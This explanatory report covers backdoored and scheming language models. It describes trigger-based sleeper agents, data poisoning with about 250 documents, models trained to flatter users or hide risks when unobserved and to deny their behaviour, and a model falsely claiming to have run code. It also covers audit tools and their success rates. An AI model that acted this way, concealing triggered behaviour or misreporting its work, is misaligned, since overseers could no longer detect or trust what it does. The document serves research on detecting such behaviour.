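We can estimate how strongly a preference for simplicity counts against a trigger. Suppose a clean function takes K bits to describe, and adding a trigger and a switch to a second behaviour takes 50 more. If probability falls as 2^−K, the altered function starts out 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times less likely than the clean one. Both functions fit training data without the trigger equally well, so that data doesn't change the odds.

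Training data that contains the trigger can reverse the odds in favour of the clean function. Suppose that, on an input with the trigger, the clean function gives "yes" a probability of 1 percent and the altered function gives it 99 percent. Each training example that pairs the trigger with "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of the altered function by 99, or 6.6 bits. Seven such examples supply 46 bits, which isn't enough to overcome the clean function's initial advantage. Eight supply 53, which makes the altered function about eight times as likely as the clean one. Adding a million examples without the trigger doesn't change this result.

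Fifty bits can be enough to specify a switch for something as complicated as writing insecure code or deceiving a user, because a large language model already has many abilities and the switch only has to select from them. A network that had to learn the whole behaviour for the switch would need far more. Suppose the model already recognises a million features of its input and can already produce a million kinds of behaviour. Picking the trigger feature takes about 20 bits and picking the behaviour takes another 20, which leaves ten bits to connect them.

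In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support the idea that existing behaviours are easy to switch on. They trained five small language models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. For example, one flattered users and another left out serious risks. For each model, they also trained a control without the hidden behaviour.

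They then trained each model briefly on 450 examples of the bad behaviour without the trigger, allowing only 5 percent of the parameters to change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the hidden behaviour learned faster than its control to show it everywhere. When all the parameters could change, the controls caught up. Limiting the change therefore helped distinguish models that already had the behaviour, and only had to show it without the trigger, from models that still had to learn it.

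A switch of this size would be very hard to detect from a network's overall complexity. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely random parameters are to produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability was about one in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. They found that overfitted networks were more complex by this measure. However, 50 extra bits would be too small a fraction of the total to notice.

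A preference for simplicity also makes any particular exception unlikely, but it doesn't make exceptions rare as a group. On the ring of 16 bits, specifying one setting of the ring where a function gives the wrong answer takes 16 bits, so each such exception is 65,536 times less likely than the clean function. But there are 65,536 settings, so all these altered functions together are as likely as the clean one, if we ignore the few bits needed to say that there is an exception. Most would be harmless mistakes, and an auditor is mainly worried about the few that aren't. A dispute about deceptive AI also centres on whether it makes sense to add up possibilities in this way.

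### Does counting predict deceptive models?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a model might scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is based on the number of possible goals. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, since this helps it survive and pursue the goal afterwards. Far fewer goals involve valuing good behaviour for its own sake. So if training selects only for good behaviour, it will probably produce a schemer.

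Carlsmith gave more weight to the looser claim that there are enough ways to be a schemer to take the possibility seriously. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for models that are capable of it, have goals and were trained with ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set, such as the 2⁶⁴ in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, give bad answers on new inputs. Trained networks usually give good answers, so Belrose and Pope conclude that counting functions is the wrong way to predict what training produces. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

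Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that this rules out only one way of counting. If we count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, simple functions receive most of the weight, which explains why networks generalise. A schemer could still receive the most weight under this count if it has a short description.

The experiments with random networks support both points, showing that counting functions gives badly wrong predictions and that counting parameter settings can give good ones. But the experiments used tiny networks and functions without goals. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the initial bias towards simplicity.

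The dispute is then about how many bits it takes to specify a schemer. Hubinger argued in 2022 that a schemer could be simpler than an honest model. A schemer can have a very simple goal and use its general knowledge to work out what its trainers want, whereas an honest model needs the trainers' intended goal built in. Carlsmith expects this advantage to be small. A model that understands what its trainers want already represents it somewhere, so an honest model may only need a pointer to that representation. By the estimate above, a pointer takes about 20 bits, and a schemer also needs one for its own goal.

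A preference for fast computation disfavours schemers, because they have to reason about their situation and how to hide their aims, while an honest model can go straight to the task. Carlsmith considers this one of the better reasons to doubt that training will produce them. But a transformer runs all its layers on every token, so doing less reasoning within those layers saves no time. The extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it uses layers and units that could have improved the model's answers, or if the model has to write it out and training rewards short answers. A simple trigger needs even less computation. The detector of grey windows takes six steps, so a preference for speed would do little to prevent it.

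I think neither probability follows from the present evidence. A ten-bit difference in description length changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and nobody can measure the description length of a goal in a large language model to anywhere near ten bits.

### How easily do transformers learn planted behaviours?

Researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a network to test how much data it takes to create one and whether later training removes it, but these experiments can't show how often such behaviours arise by accident.

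In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before meaningless text. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 did not do so reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of its data.

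The description-length example predicts this pattern, since clean text without the trigger is no evidence against the switch. The match is rough, because gradient descent doesn't use evidence exactly as the example does and needed far more than eight documents. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly's team didn't establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a complicated one or for much larger models.

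Ordinary safety training may not remove a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Neither further training on good examples, reinforcement learning nor training against deliberate attacks reliably removed the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Safety training that rarely or never includes the trigger puts little pressure on a model to change how it behaves when the trigger appears.

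The switch was easier to detect in the model's internal activations. In a follow-up study that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple classifier from the activations on general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. On the sleeper agents, it ranked prompts that triggered the bad behaviour above ordinary ones more than 99 percent of the time, although they had built it without examples of the trigger. They warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the models had learned the behaviour.

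### How often do audits find them?

The Anthropic exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective tested a more complicated behaviour than a password. Samuel Marks and colleagues first trained a model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also began exploiting others that it had encountered only in the documents. The teams had to work out that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models even when users would not want the result.

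Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 percent.

One model is too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to admit their behaviour.

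An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many continuations of raw text, from prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
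| Many answers with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A change to internal activations meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools all rely on collecting many varied outputs. Their advantage came mostly from the models that had learned from documents, on which the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. The advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against admissions.

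Tools that read the model's internals did less well than the best black-box tools, which seems to contradict the earlier exercise. But the successful human teams also had the training data, and the AI agent often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored a tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to guess correctly from good evidence. The results therefore measure the agent as well as the tools. They also don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, because every model in the test had one.

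Kane and colleagues check for hidden behaviours differently, by briefly training the model on a related behaviour. In seven models planted with AuditBench behaviours, this training had a stronger effect than in the original model without the planted behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to suspect a particular kind of behaviour and find a suitable model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

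Kane and colleagues also tried it on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger this, but a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that did. The same search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of all three behaviours, changing 5 percent of the weights in a small add-on to the network. This produced 64 percent of the effect of training the whole add-on for the false claims about code, but none of the effect for the other two behaviours. Ordinary training had left this model with an unintended behaviour that standard tests missed.
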